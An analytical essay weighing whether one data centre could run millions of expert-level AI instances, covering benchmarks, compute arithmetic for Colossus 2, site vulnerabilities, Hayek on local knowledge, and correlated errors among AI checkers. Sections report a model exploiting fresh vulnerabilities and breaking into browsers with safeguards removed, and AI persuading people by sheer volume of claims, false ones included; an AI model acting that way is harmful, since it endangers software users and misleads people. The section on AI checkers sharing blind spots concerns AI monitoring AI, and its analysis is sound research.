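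Outsiders have confirmed some of the companies' figures on newer programming tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 57.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, measured 56%. Astra is well ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (37%), but neither source gives a score for human programmers, so the results don't show how it compares with an expert.

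### Computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI suspected that the models' training data might have included some of these vulnerabilities, so it assembled a new set using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and Sol scored 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, but the drops are so large that the perfect score is a poor measure of how well Astra can exploit a flaw that wasn't in its training data.

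The best evidence of practical skill came as a by-product of Astra's work on the new set, during which it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts who tested it without its usual safeguards also found that it could use such vulnerabilities to break into well-protected web browsers. Security specialists are paid to find flaws like these in real software, so this work goes beyond a test. But OpenAI doesn't say how many flaws a good human team would have found in the same time and for the same money, so we can't tell whether Astra gets better results than the experts.

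### Mathematics and the question of new questions

FrontierMath, published by Epoch AI, is a set of difficult maths problems whose answers a computer can check. GPT-5.5 solved 35.4% of an earlier version of Tier 4, the hardest part, and OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra on the current version. Astra scored lower in the life sciences, where OpenAI reports 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. Scores on unrelated tests aren't comparable point for point, but AI has much more room to improve on these two.

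Somebody already knew the answer to almost every problem in these tests. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in a 2025 essay replying to Amodei that this makes them a poor measure of whether AI can make discoveries. He thinks the best scientists ask questions nobody else has thought of, often by doubting what everybody believes, and that this is a different skill from answering the questions a teacher sets. On this view, a data centre full of AI systems that excel only at answering set questions would not make discoveries like Einstein's.

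The mathematical results of 2026 seriously challenge part of this argument. No teacher had the answer to the Riemann hypothesis or the fluid-flow problem. If the proofs are right, AI systems can do more than reproduce what people already know.

The results have not all had the same scrutiny. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is machine-verified, as VentureBeat reported, a separate program has checked every step by fixed rules. That is strong evidence, because the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument sounds, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement it checked is really the Riemann hypothesis. The fluid-flow proof was still in dispute when the press reported it. OpenAI announced two further results, on the gaps between prime numbers, when it launched Astra, but its announcement is not independent confirmation.

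Even if every proof holds, Wolf's other point still stands, because the results show AI finding new answers to old questions but not choosing good questions itself. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and people decided long ago that the fluid-flow problem was worth solving. By VentureBeat's account, people also still set the agenda.

How much this matters depends on the profession. Tax lawyers and structural engineers mostly answer their clients' questions, and many distinguished mathematicians have made their names by proving other people's conjectures. Wolf's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI could direct a research programme unaided, but a weak one to doubt that it could outperform most specialists at most of their work.

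### Persuasion

The study with the strongest human opponents is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

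The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

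Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each earlier conversation had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours of this they were perhaps one point more persuasive, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. Across all groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more people. Accuracy hardly mattered, since false claims were about as persuasive as true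 ones and participants were bad at telling them apart. The AI seems to have won by saying more rather than arguing better, although tying with champion debaters at their own pace is impressive.

In the last experiment, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This counts as outperforming professionals in practice, though only for small sums and in text. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, and the participants, unlike most people approached on their doorstep, had agreed in advance to have a conversation.

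The effects had largely faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. An operator who wanted to change public opinion in a country would have to keep the conversations going, but the fading might not matter to one who wanted an immediate donation or a vote the next day.

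### Forecasting

Forecasting is easier to score than persuasion, because the event either happens or doesn't. In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. It combined the forecasts within each team and scored the bots against the professionals, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The bots scored −1.25, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win may have been luck. In the previous comparison, in 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. But nine of the ten professionals in the 2026 comparison each beat every individual bot.

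AI did better still over the summer. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so a few surprising events can decide it. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies says tournament wins are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

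The Forecasting Research Institute suggested in July that AI had matched "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record, on an ongoing test called ForecastBench. That comparison is indirect. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, by Lightning Rod, a company with a model in the ranking, acknowledges that the human panel last took part in 2024 and answered different questions. Together, the results put the best AI forecasters level or very nearly level with the best people, but not clearly ahead.

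For a head of state, knowing whether a party will win an election is less useful than knowing what would happen to the economy if it did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, and specialists think they remain behind the top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody observes the economy under the party that lost.

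### Whether fast feedback explains the pattern

One hypothesis that would explain many of these results is that AI leads where feedback is fast and clear, and lags where it is slow or disputed. Fast, clear feedback could help in training, because problems that a program can mark are the easiest to train on. It could also help in use, because an instance that can test its own work can keep trying until it succeeds.

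Writing exploits fits the hypothesis very well, because it is clear within seconds, and beyond dispute, whether the attacker's code runs. Mathematics fits for similar reasons, at least where a computer can check the answer or the proof.

Persuasion doesn't fit this pattern. People in a conversation can't see how far the other person's opinion has moved, and the other person often doesn't know either. The AI systems that beat the debaters were general models instructed to provide information, and they won because they could produce facts so quickly. The coached debaters barely improved, even though they saw exactly how well each of their conversations had worked.

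Forecasting suggests that developers can sometimes speed up feedback. A person has to wait months to learn whether a forecast was right, but a company can show its bot only the news from before a past event, have it make a forecast, and mark the answer immediately. It can then wipe the bot's memory and try different instructions. No human forecaster can practise this way. These tests are risky as proof of skill, however, because information about the outcome can leak into them, so *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts claims of parity based on past events.

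AI systems can still fail tasks that have clear marking criteria. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best system completed 45.9% of 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes. Its average score was 77.4%, so it often did most of a task but failed to complete it. There is no human score, and some experts might fail too.

The freelance projects suggest that the system must be able to perceive the feedback, a condition the hypothesis leaves out. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and playtesting a fast video game as jobs that a skilled person does quickly and current models can't do. Both give immediate feedback, but a model that can't reliably hear a wrong note, as a musician does, can't use that feedback to correct its transcription.

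This suggests that some of AI's weaknesses will last longer than others. Better hearing, vision and control of software should help with music, animation and design, and the best score on the freelance projects has risen about sixfold in less than a year. Better perception would help much less with military strategy or economic policy, where results take years to appear and can still be disputed when they do.

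## How many experts one data centre could run

In the tests of diagnosis, planning and office work, each task needed one instance or a small team of them. A country of geniuses needs millions at the same moment. Published figures allow a rough check of the capacity premise, that one site could run so many:

instances = chips × tokens per second per chip × utilisation ÷ tokens per second per instance

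The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Utilisation is the fraction of their capacity used for the work in question. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips that can each generate 2,000 tokens a second, and utilisation is 50%. If each instance generates 50 tokens a second, the site can run 20,000 instances.

Tokens per second per chip is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on the model, how much text each task involves and how many tasks share the hardware.

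### Batching, memory and speed

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. To write one token, the rack must read about 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes just under a thousandth of a second. Running a single task this way would leave most of the rack's arithmetic units idle. Operators therefore use batching, in which the rack reads the weights once and writes the next token of every task in the batch.

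In Epoch AI's idealised version, each task has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The rack takes about 0.87 seconds to write the output for a batch of ten tasks and about 1.27 seconds for a batch of 800, so it does 80 times the work in less than one and a half times the time. Larger batches stop helping at about 870 tasks, when arithmetic becomes the slowest step and doubling the batch doubles the time.

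A rack with a full batch has a fixed total output, so if each instance runs twice as fast, the rack can run only half as many. Very fast instances also need small batches, which reduce the total output. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that measures this trade-off between speed and number of instances by replaying recorded programming sessions and adding agents until they become too slow.

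Long tasks also take up memory. A model stores intermediate results for all the text it has read so far in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text for each new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens, so a task with 128,000 tokens of patient records or program code would need about 4.5 gigabytes. All tasks in a batch share the model's weights, but each needs its own cache. With about 110 of these long tasks in a batch, the rack has to read as much cache as weights for every token it writes.

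*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) calls memory capacity an extremely important limit on running agents and says the usual performance models leave it out. Agents accumulate text as they work. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. These are much cheaper than new text, but they still take up memory.

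### A worked example: Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, whose chips belong to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists about 110,000 GB200 chips, at least 330,000 newer GB300s, 946 megawatts of power for the computers, and a cost of $35.8 billion. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second in November, behind Amazon and Anthropic's 1,037-megawatt site at New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimated its figures from satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings, and expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

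Epoch AI calculated the total throughput of the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips running Kimi K2.6, corrected for inefficiencies seen in real tests. Dividing that total by the number of chips gives the throughput per chip for each of three input lengths. The table below assumes 35 tokens a second per instance, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable, and 44% utilisation, Epoch AI's estimate of the share of OpenAI's computing that went to inference in 2025.

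| Case | Input for every 1,000 tokens written | Tokens per second per chip | Instances at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 tokens | 5,900 | 33 million |
| Middle | 25,000 tokens | 1,800 | 10 million |
| Low | 128,000 tokens | 150 | 0.8 million |

The low case is probably too low, because Epoch AI treats each request as new, while a real agent would already have most of its text in the cache.

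The middle case has some independent support. NVIDIA reports that one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at 30 tokens a second each in the AA-AgentPerf test, using another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is about 1,700 tokens a second per chip when all the agents are writing. NVIDIA submitted the set-up for its own chips, but Artificial Analysis ran and verified it. Artificial Analysis also lists the slowest speed in the test as 20 tokens a second, which would lower the figure to about 1,150.

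Colossus 2's chip count implies about 25 million agents with the whole site in use, even if the older GB200s do as well as the GB300s. Multiplying NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt by the site's 946 megawatts would give about 58 million. That is too high because the test counts only the power that the accelerators draw, and a data centre also has to power ordinary processors and networking.

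### From instances to full-time experts

An instance can work 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses this ratio to convert a number of agents into an equivalent number of workers. By this method, the 10 million instances in the middle case would work as many hours as about 41 million full-time employees. However, an instance may produce much more or much less in an hour than an expert does.

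Counting the tokens needed for a piece of work gets closer to output. Denain, Ho and Sevilla did this in October 2025 in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Kimi K2.6 scores about the same as GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the range is a reasonable guide to what it would need. The conversion is then:

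full-time experts = tokens per day ÷ tokens per expert's working day × 7/5

The last factor accounts for the data centre running at weekends too. The formula leaves out the speed of each instance because, if the site's total output stays the same, half as many instances at twice the speed do the same work in a day.

| Case | Tokens per day | Tokens per expert's working day | Full-time experts |
|---|---|---|---|
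| High | 98 trillion | 0.8 million | 170 million |
| Middle | 30 trillion | 2.5 million | 17 million |
| Low | 2.5 trillion | 8 million | 430,000 |

The United States has roughly a million practising doctors. Colossus 2 could do the desk work of fewer than half that number of people in the low case, and 17 times that number in the middle case. The comparison is rough because the token counts come from programming work, and nobody has published a similar count for a doctor's day.

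These figures also assume that the model is good enough to do the work. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. Kimi K2.6 is weaker than the best of these models.

Stronger models need more hardware. Li and Bye estimate that the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million for frontier models, the most capable available. Each frontier agent therefore needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one running DeepSeek. In the middle case, this reduces the 17 million experts to about 300,000 to 1.5 million. A data centre running only frontier models could thus replace the working hours of perhaps a third to all of a large country's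 doctors, but would have little capacity left to replace its lawyers and engineers.

### Amodei's 50 million and other estimates

Denain and colleagues estimate that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. Each of Amodei's 50 million geniuses, working at ten times human speed, would therefore need about 83 tokens a second, and all of them would need about 4.2 billion. In the middle case, all the chips in Colossus 2 would produce about 780 million tokens a second. The geniuses would fill at least five or six such sites if they were copies of Kimi K2.6, and at least 60 if they were copies of today's best models.

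The number of experts depends on whether one counts copies of the system or the amount of thinking they do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that a leading company would run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power, mostly on specialised chips. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people at normal speed.

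Denain and colleagues estimated 7 million digital workers for the whole of OpenAI in 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The middle case for Colossus 2 is more than double that, mainly because it is based on the site writing 30 trillion tokens a day, compared with their 19 trillion for OpenAI, and because it includes weekends. Li and Bye's estimate for frontier models, equal to the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers, is much higher because it covers the world's chips rather than one company's.

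Once the estimates refer to the same hardware, the choice of model matters most, because it can change the answer by a factor of 58. The amount of text per task can change it by a factor of about 40, and the tokens needed per task by a factor of 10. By comparison, the number of chips at Colossus 2 is known quite precisely. Anyone who claims that a building holds a country's worth of experts should therefore say which model they mean and how long its tasks are.

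The totals are also rising quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew much faster than its raw computing, which grew 2.6 times. Part of that growth was a one-off, because the step from NVIDIA's H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight and Epoch AI expects the next step to multiply it by about 2.2, according to a Russian report on the same work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). NVIDIA claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, but an outside review of that result was still pending.

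Software and cheaper hardware together have had an even larger effect, cutting the price of a fixed level of performance about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, in about two years a data centre with Colossus 2's budget could run 50 million copies of a model as good as today's best. By then the operator would probably want a newer, larger model, and could run far fewer copies of it.

### What else the chips have to do

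An operator can rarely give a whole site to its own AI experts. If 44% of a company's computing goes to inference, the other 56% goes to training and experiments, and a company that stopped those would soon have an outdated model. Most of the 44% already serves customers. Epoch AI's proxies suggest demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic has cut some users' quotas at peak hours.

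SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming software, also run work there. SpaceXAI can't direct Anthropic's instances, so the building holds several systems by the test of control. To reach the numbers in the tables, one company would have to end or break its agreements with the others.

Cost also limits use. At $35.8 billion for 440,000 chips, the site costs about $81,000 per chip. Spread over five years of continuous work, that is about $1.90 an hour before electricity and staff. If one chip runs between one and five frontier agents, as Li and Bye's figures imply, the equipment for each agent costs about 40 cents to $1.90 an hour.

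Customers pay more than that. Denain and colleagues put GPT-5's price for an hour-long programming task at $1 to $10, compared with the $50 to $100 a software engineer might earn. A forum comment under *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* cites an Anthropic experiment in which automated researchers cost about $22 an hour. Heavy use becomes expensive because agents writing software use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat or reasoning about code, according to a Stanford study reported by Quartz.

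When the operator uses an instance for its own purposes, it gives up the money a customer would have paid for it. At $10 an hour, a million instances running all year would cost almost $88 billion in lost sales, more than twice the price of the data centre. A government at war might disregard that cost, but a company would accept it only for work with a very large return, such as designing its next model, and would be unlikely to accept it for reading every routine scan in the country.

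### Why put the system in one place?

Training is the best reason to concentrate chips. In each training step, thousands of chips work on different examples, and they have to combine their adjustments to the model's weights before the next step can begin. For a model with a trillion weights, the adjustments amount to about two terabytes, at two bytes each. A fast long-distance link of 100 gigabits a second would take nearly three minutes to carry them, and the chips would spend much of that time waiting. Inside a data centre, many short connections carry the adjustments in parallel.

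Developers can train a model across several data centres by laying more fibre between sites, compressing the adjustments, or letting each site take many steps before it exchanges results. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models this way in 2023. Others may have to do the same, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, more than twice the roughly 1.1 million in Colossus 2. An H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one of NVIDIA's older H100 chips.

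Inference needs tight links only among the chips that hold one copy of the model. Kimi K2.6 fits comfortably in a rack, so for inference Colossus 2 works as some 6,100 separate machines that don't need to communicate. The operator could put half of them in another country without losing any instances. Companies already spread their capacity across sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's computing drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about twice the power of Colossus 2. The term "site" is also loose, since Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

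Distance from the data centre delays responses, which matters more for some tasks than for others. A signal in optical fibre takes about a thousandth of a second to travel 100 kilometres and back, so a user 10,000 kilometres away waits an extra tenth of a second, plus any delay from network equipment.

| Task | Effect of a tenth of a second's delay |
|---|---|
| Reading a scan or drafting a contract | Nobody would notice |
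| Talking to a patient | A slight pause before each reply |
| An agent consulting a distant database 200 times | About 20 seconds in total |
| Guiding an interceptor towards a missile flying at a kilometre a second | The target has moved 100 metres |
| Splitting one copy of a model between two sites | At least a tenth of a second added to every token |

The last row is why operators keep each copy together. Epoch AI finds that even within a building, network delays are a critical limit on how fast a model can run. For most professional work, though, the system can be almost anywhere, and an operator could place a smaller model near the few tasks that need a faster response.

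The capacity premise therefore requires the operator to control enough chips, which can be spread across 20 sites, so the phrase "in one data centre" describes it poorly. One large site is still cheaper to run per chip if land and power are available there, and it has fewer entrances to guard. But a rival who wanted to stop the system would have only one place to attack.

### Power, cooling, cables and attack

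A site like Colossus 2 needs roughly as much electricity as a city, and needs it continuously. The builders installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because they expected quicker approval there, and the site also has large batteries. The turbines make the site less dependent on the public grid but more dependent on gas deliveries and on the lines from the turbines to the chips. The batteries help with short interruptions but can catch fire. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public computer systems offline.

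Almost all the electricity becomes heat. If the cooling fails, the chips have to slow down or stop within minutes, even with full power. A cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on CME, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for about ten hours in November 2025. Colossus 2 relies on rows of outdoor chillers and fans, which are hard to protect. Epoch AI uses satellite images of this equipment to estimate the site's capacity, and a military planner could use the same images to choose targets.

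Cut cables are usually easier to work around. After several undersea cables were cut in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft warned its cloud customers of slower traffic and rerouted their data. A data centre with only a few fibre routes out would have fewer alternatives, and its instances could keep running without their answers reaching anyone outside.

Armed attack is also a real risk. Amazon said in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. Those sites mostly served ordinary businesses. A site that gave one country a large military advantage would be a far more attractive target, and an enemy could shut it down by disabling the electrical transformers or the cooling, without destroying the chips. An employee with access to the control systems might also be able to shut it down.

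An operator that lost its data centre could restart the AI as soon as it found other chips, provided it had kept a copy of the weights elsewhere. The weights of Kimi K2.6 would fit on a portable hard drive. But finding 440,000 chips at short notice would be very difficult while demand exceeds supply. Until it had them all, the operator would have to choose which of its millions of experts to bring back.

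Human experts don't fail together in this way. A power cut may close a hospital, but cardiologists elsewhere in the country can keep working. A health service that had handed diagnosis to instances at one site could lose all of them in an afternoon, and its own doctors might by then be out of practice. Using several sites would protect it against fires and drones, but not against faults in the software they share. In October 2025, one such fault in Amazon's northern Virginia region, which consists of many separate buildings, disrupted banks, games and messaging services around the world.

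## What one system needs in order to act in many places

The reach premise is that a system's instances get the information, access and authority their work requires. A data centre could run ten million instances and still be unable to change one patient's prescription, because the hospital controls almost everything the change depends on.

### Changing one prescription

Suppose a woman in hospital takes a heart drug that the kidneys clear from the body. This morning's blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, so her usual dose may now be poisonous. An AI system in another country could work out a safer dose in seconds, but the system needs a good deal from the hospital before she can receive that dose.

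| Step | What the system needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | The blood test, her weight, and what she has actually swallowed | The record lists a drug that she has been refusing |
| Choosing a new dose | Her history and the hospital's drug list | Half her notes are at another hospital |
| Placing the order | A login and permission to prescribe | Only a licensed clinician may sign |
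| Giving the drug | A pharmacist and a nurse | The nurse has already given the old dose |
| Learning the result | Another blood test, and somebody who notices that she feels sick | No report reaches the system |

An AI can make more mistakes about local circumstances than about medicine. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model reviewed the records of 277 patients in north-west England. An experienced clinician then judged its advice. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem with their medicines, but its whole answer was right for only 46.9% of the 277. Wrong medical facts accounted for 14% of its 178 failures, and in the rest it misjudged the circumstances. In one case, it treated two prescriptions for the same blood pressure drug as a mistake, when the doctor had combined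 two tablets because no single one contains 3.75 milligrams. It also recommended that a frail 80-year-old restart four kinds of heart medicine that she had stopped nine months earlier.

The model dates from August 2025 and received only coded entries, without the doctors' written notes. A newer model with the notes would probably do better. But the clinician saw the model's advice before judging it, which may have biased the results in the model's favour.

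The study also shows that a record may reveal little about whether advice was good. After 30.8% of the reviews that recorded a problem, the patient's medicines changed within three months, compared with 30.2% of the reviews that found none. A system that learned only from such records would have difficulty telling which reviews were useful.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could search a patient's record and order drugs, tests and referrals through the standard interface that commercial record systems use. The 100 tasks came from real consultations between family doctors and specialists, and needed 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46% of them. The models' failures were spread across finding facts, reasoning about them and placing orders.

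Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task takes 27 calls and every call has to be right, an agent that gets 97% of its calls right will finish only about 44% of such tasks. To finish 95%, it would need to get 99.8% of calls right.

### Hayek's argument

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek gave a general reason to expect trouble with local facts. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. Hayek, also an economist, replied that no board could get the information, because much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which vehicle is about to travel half empty or which warehouse has stock to spare. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, which changes by the hour and which they often can't put into words. Hayek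 therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide, using prices as a guide to what everybody else needs.

A nurse may notice that a patient gets dizzy on standing up and never write it down. A data centre can assign a separate instance of the AI to every ward, which is an advantage over a central planning board that passes everything through a few overworked officials. But each instance still has only the information that a person or device has recorded.

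### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's reply

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case because it can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and lets a centre process much more of it.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its two cafés. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so whoever owns a café has more bargaining power when the parties later divide the income. Each party first decides how much effort to put into tasks such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then split the income by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds by joining, taken over all the orders in which the three could join.

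Two numbers do most of the work. The first, *λ*, is the factor by which joint direction of both cafés raises the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, *α*, is the share of that effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. If headquarters owns the cafés, working with it contributes *λ*/6 to a manager's incentive. If the manager owns the café, working with headquarters contributes only 1/6, but being able to walk away with the café adds *α*/2. Central ownership is certain to be better when the first incentive is larger:

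*λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, which is the same as *λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value on their own, coordination would have to make effort at least 60% more valuable. Central ownership can also be better below that threshold, because it always gives headquarters a stronger incentive.

In the model, Hayek's point becomes the assumption that only the manager can hold the local knowledge and that the café is worthless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the café. If headquarters owned it anyway, the manager would lose a fallback and make less effort, so local ownership is better however large *λ* is. But if AI can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from till receipts, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and the rule above applies again.

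The other change concerns capacity. Suppose there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can take in information about only *K* of them at a time. Central ownership is then certain to be better when:

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.2, central control makes sense only if *λ* exceeds about 12 when headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 when it can handle 50, and 1.2 when it can handle them all. A head office with enough instances can therefore use central control in cases where it would make no sense for a small one.

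The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out samples. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and head office came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' market share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

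Most of this happened before language models existed, so it is evidence about the effects of cheaper information in general. Other causes, such as lenient merger control, may explain part of the rise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention only one trial of a language model as a shopkeeper, run by Anthropic, and it failed to make a profit.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to remain better in some situations. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a doctor reads in a patient's face, and rare cases leave little data to learn from. Links can be slow or fail, so a Mars rover has to steer itself, and a battalion that has lost radio contact has to make its own decisions. The law may require a human decision, or people may prefer a human judge. The two researchers expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy, although local decisions may remain better in turbulent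 periods.

In their model, a manager whose knowledge passes to headquarters has less bargaining power, and so less reason to acquire or share that knowledge. Nurses might respond in the same way to a system that records everything they notice.

Some owners of knowledge have a much stronger bargaining position than a café manager. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that governments hold assets that AI developers lack, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws. A developer whose system needed those assets would have to share control with the government that owned them.

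### When every copy makes the same mistake

A hospital could ask a second instance to check the first one's prescriptions. Suppose that each checker misses 5% of dangerous errors. If they miss errors independently, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they always miss the same ones, both will miss 5%, and the second check is worthless. For a miss rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between the two checkers' misses:

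share that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation | Errors that get past both checkers, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 215 |
| 0.8 | 405 |
| 1 | 500 |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit. Two instances of one model share their weights, so their errors should correlate strongly, though not perfectly, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The results from Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how strong the correlation is. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 46%, so if its attempts had been independent, it would have completed about 10% of the tasks three times out of three. It did so for 28%, which means that it tended to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others.

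Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

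In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while nine independent voters of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle’s Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three developers, though some of the outcomes were probably in some of the models' training data.

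Doctors have found the same pattern in medical images. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real cases, mostly involving bones and joints. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. The doctors had picked cases that they expected AI to get wrong, so the study doesn't show how often the systems would fail on the same cases on an ordinary ward.

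*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that some of this agreement may only reflect how hard the questions are. Models will fail together on hard questions even if nothing else connects them, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how a researcher adjusts for difficulty. Kohli adjusted for it using how much 100 people had disagreed about each question, and this explained less than 14% of the shortfall on the main test. The cause matters little to a patient, because an error gets through even if both checkers missed it only because the case was hard.

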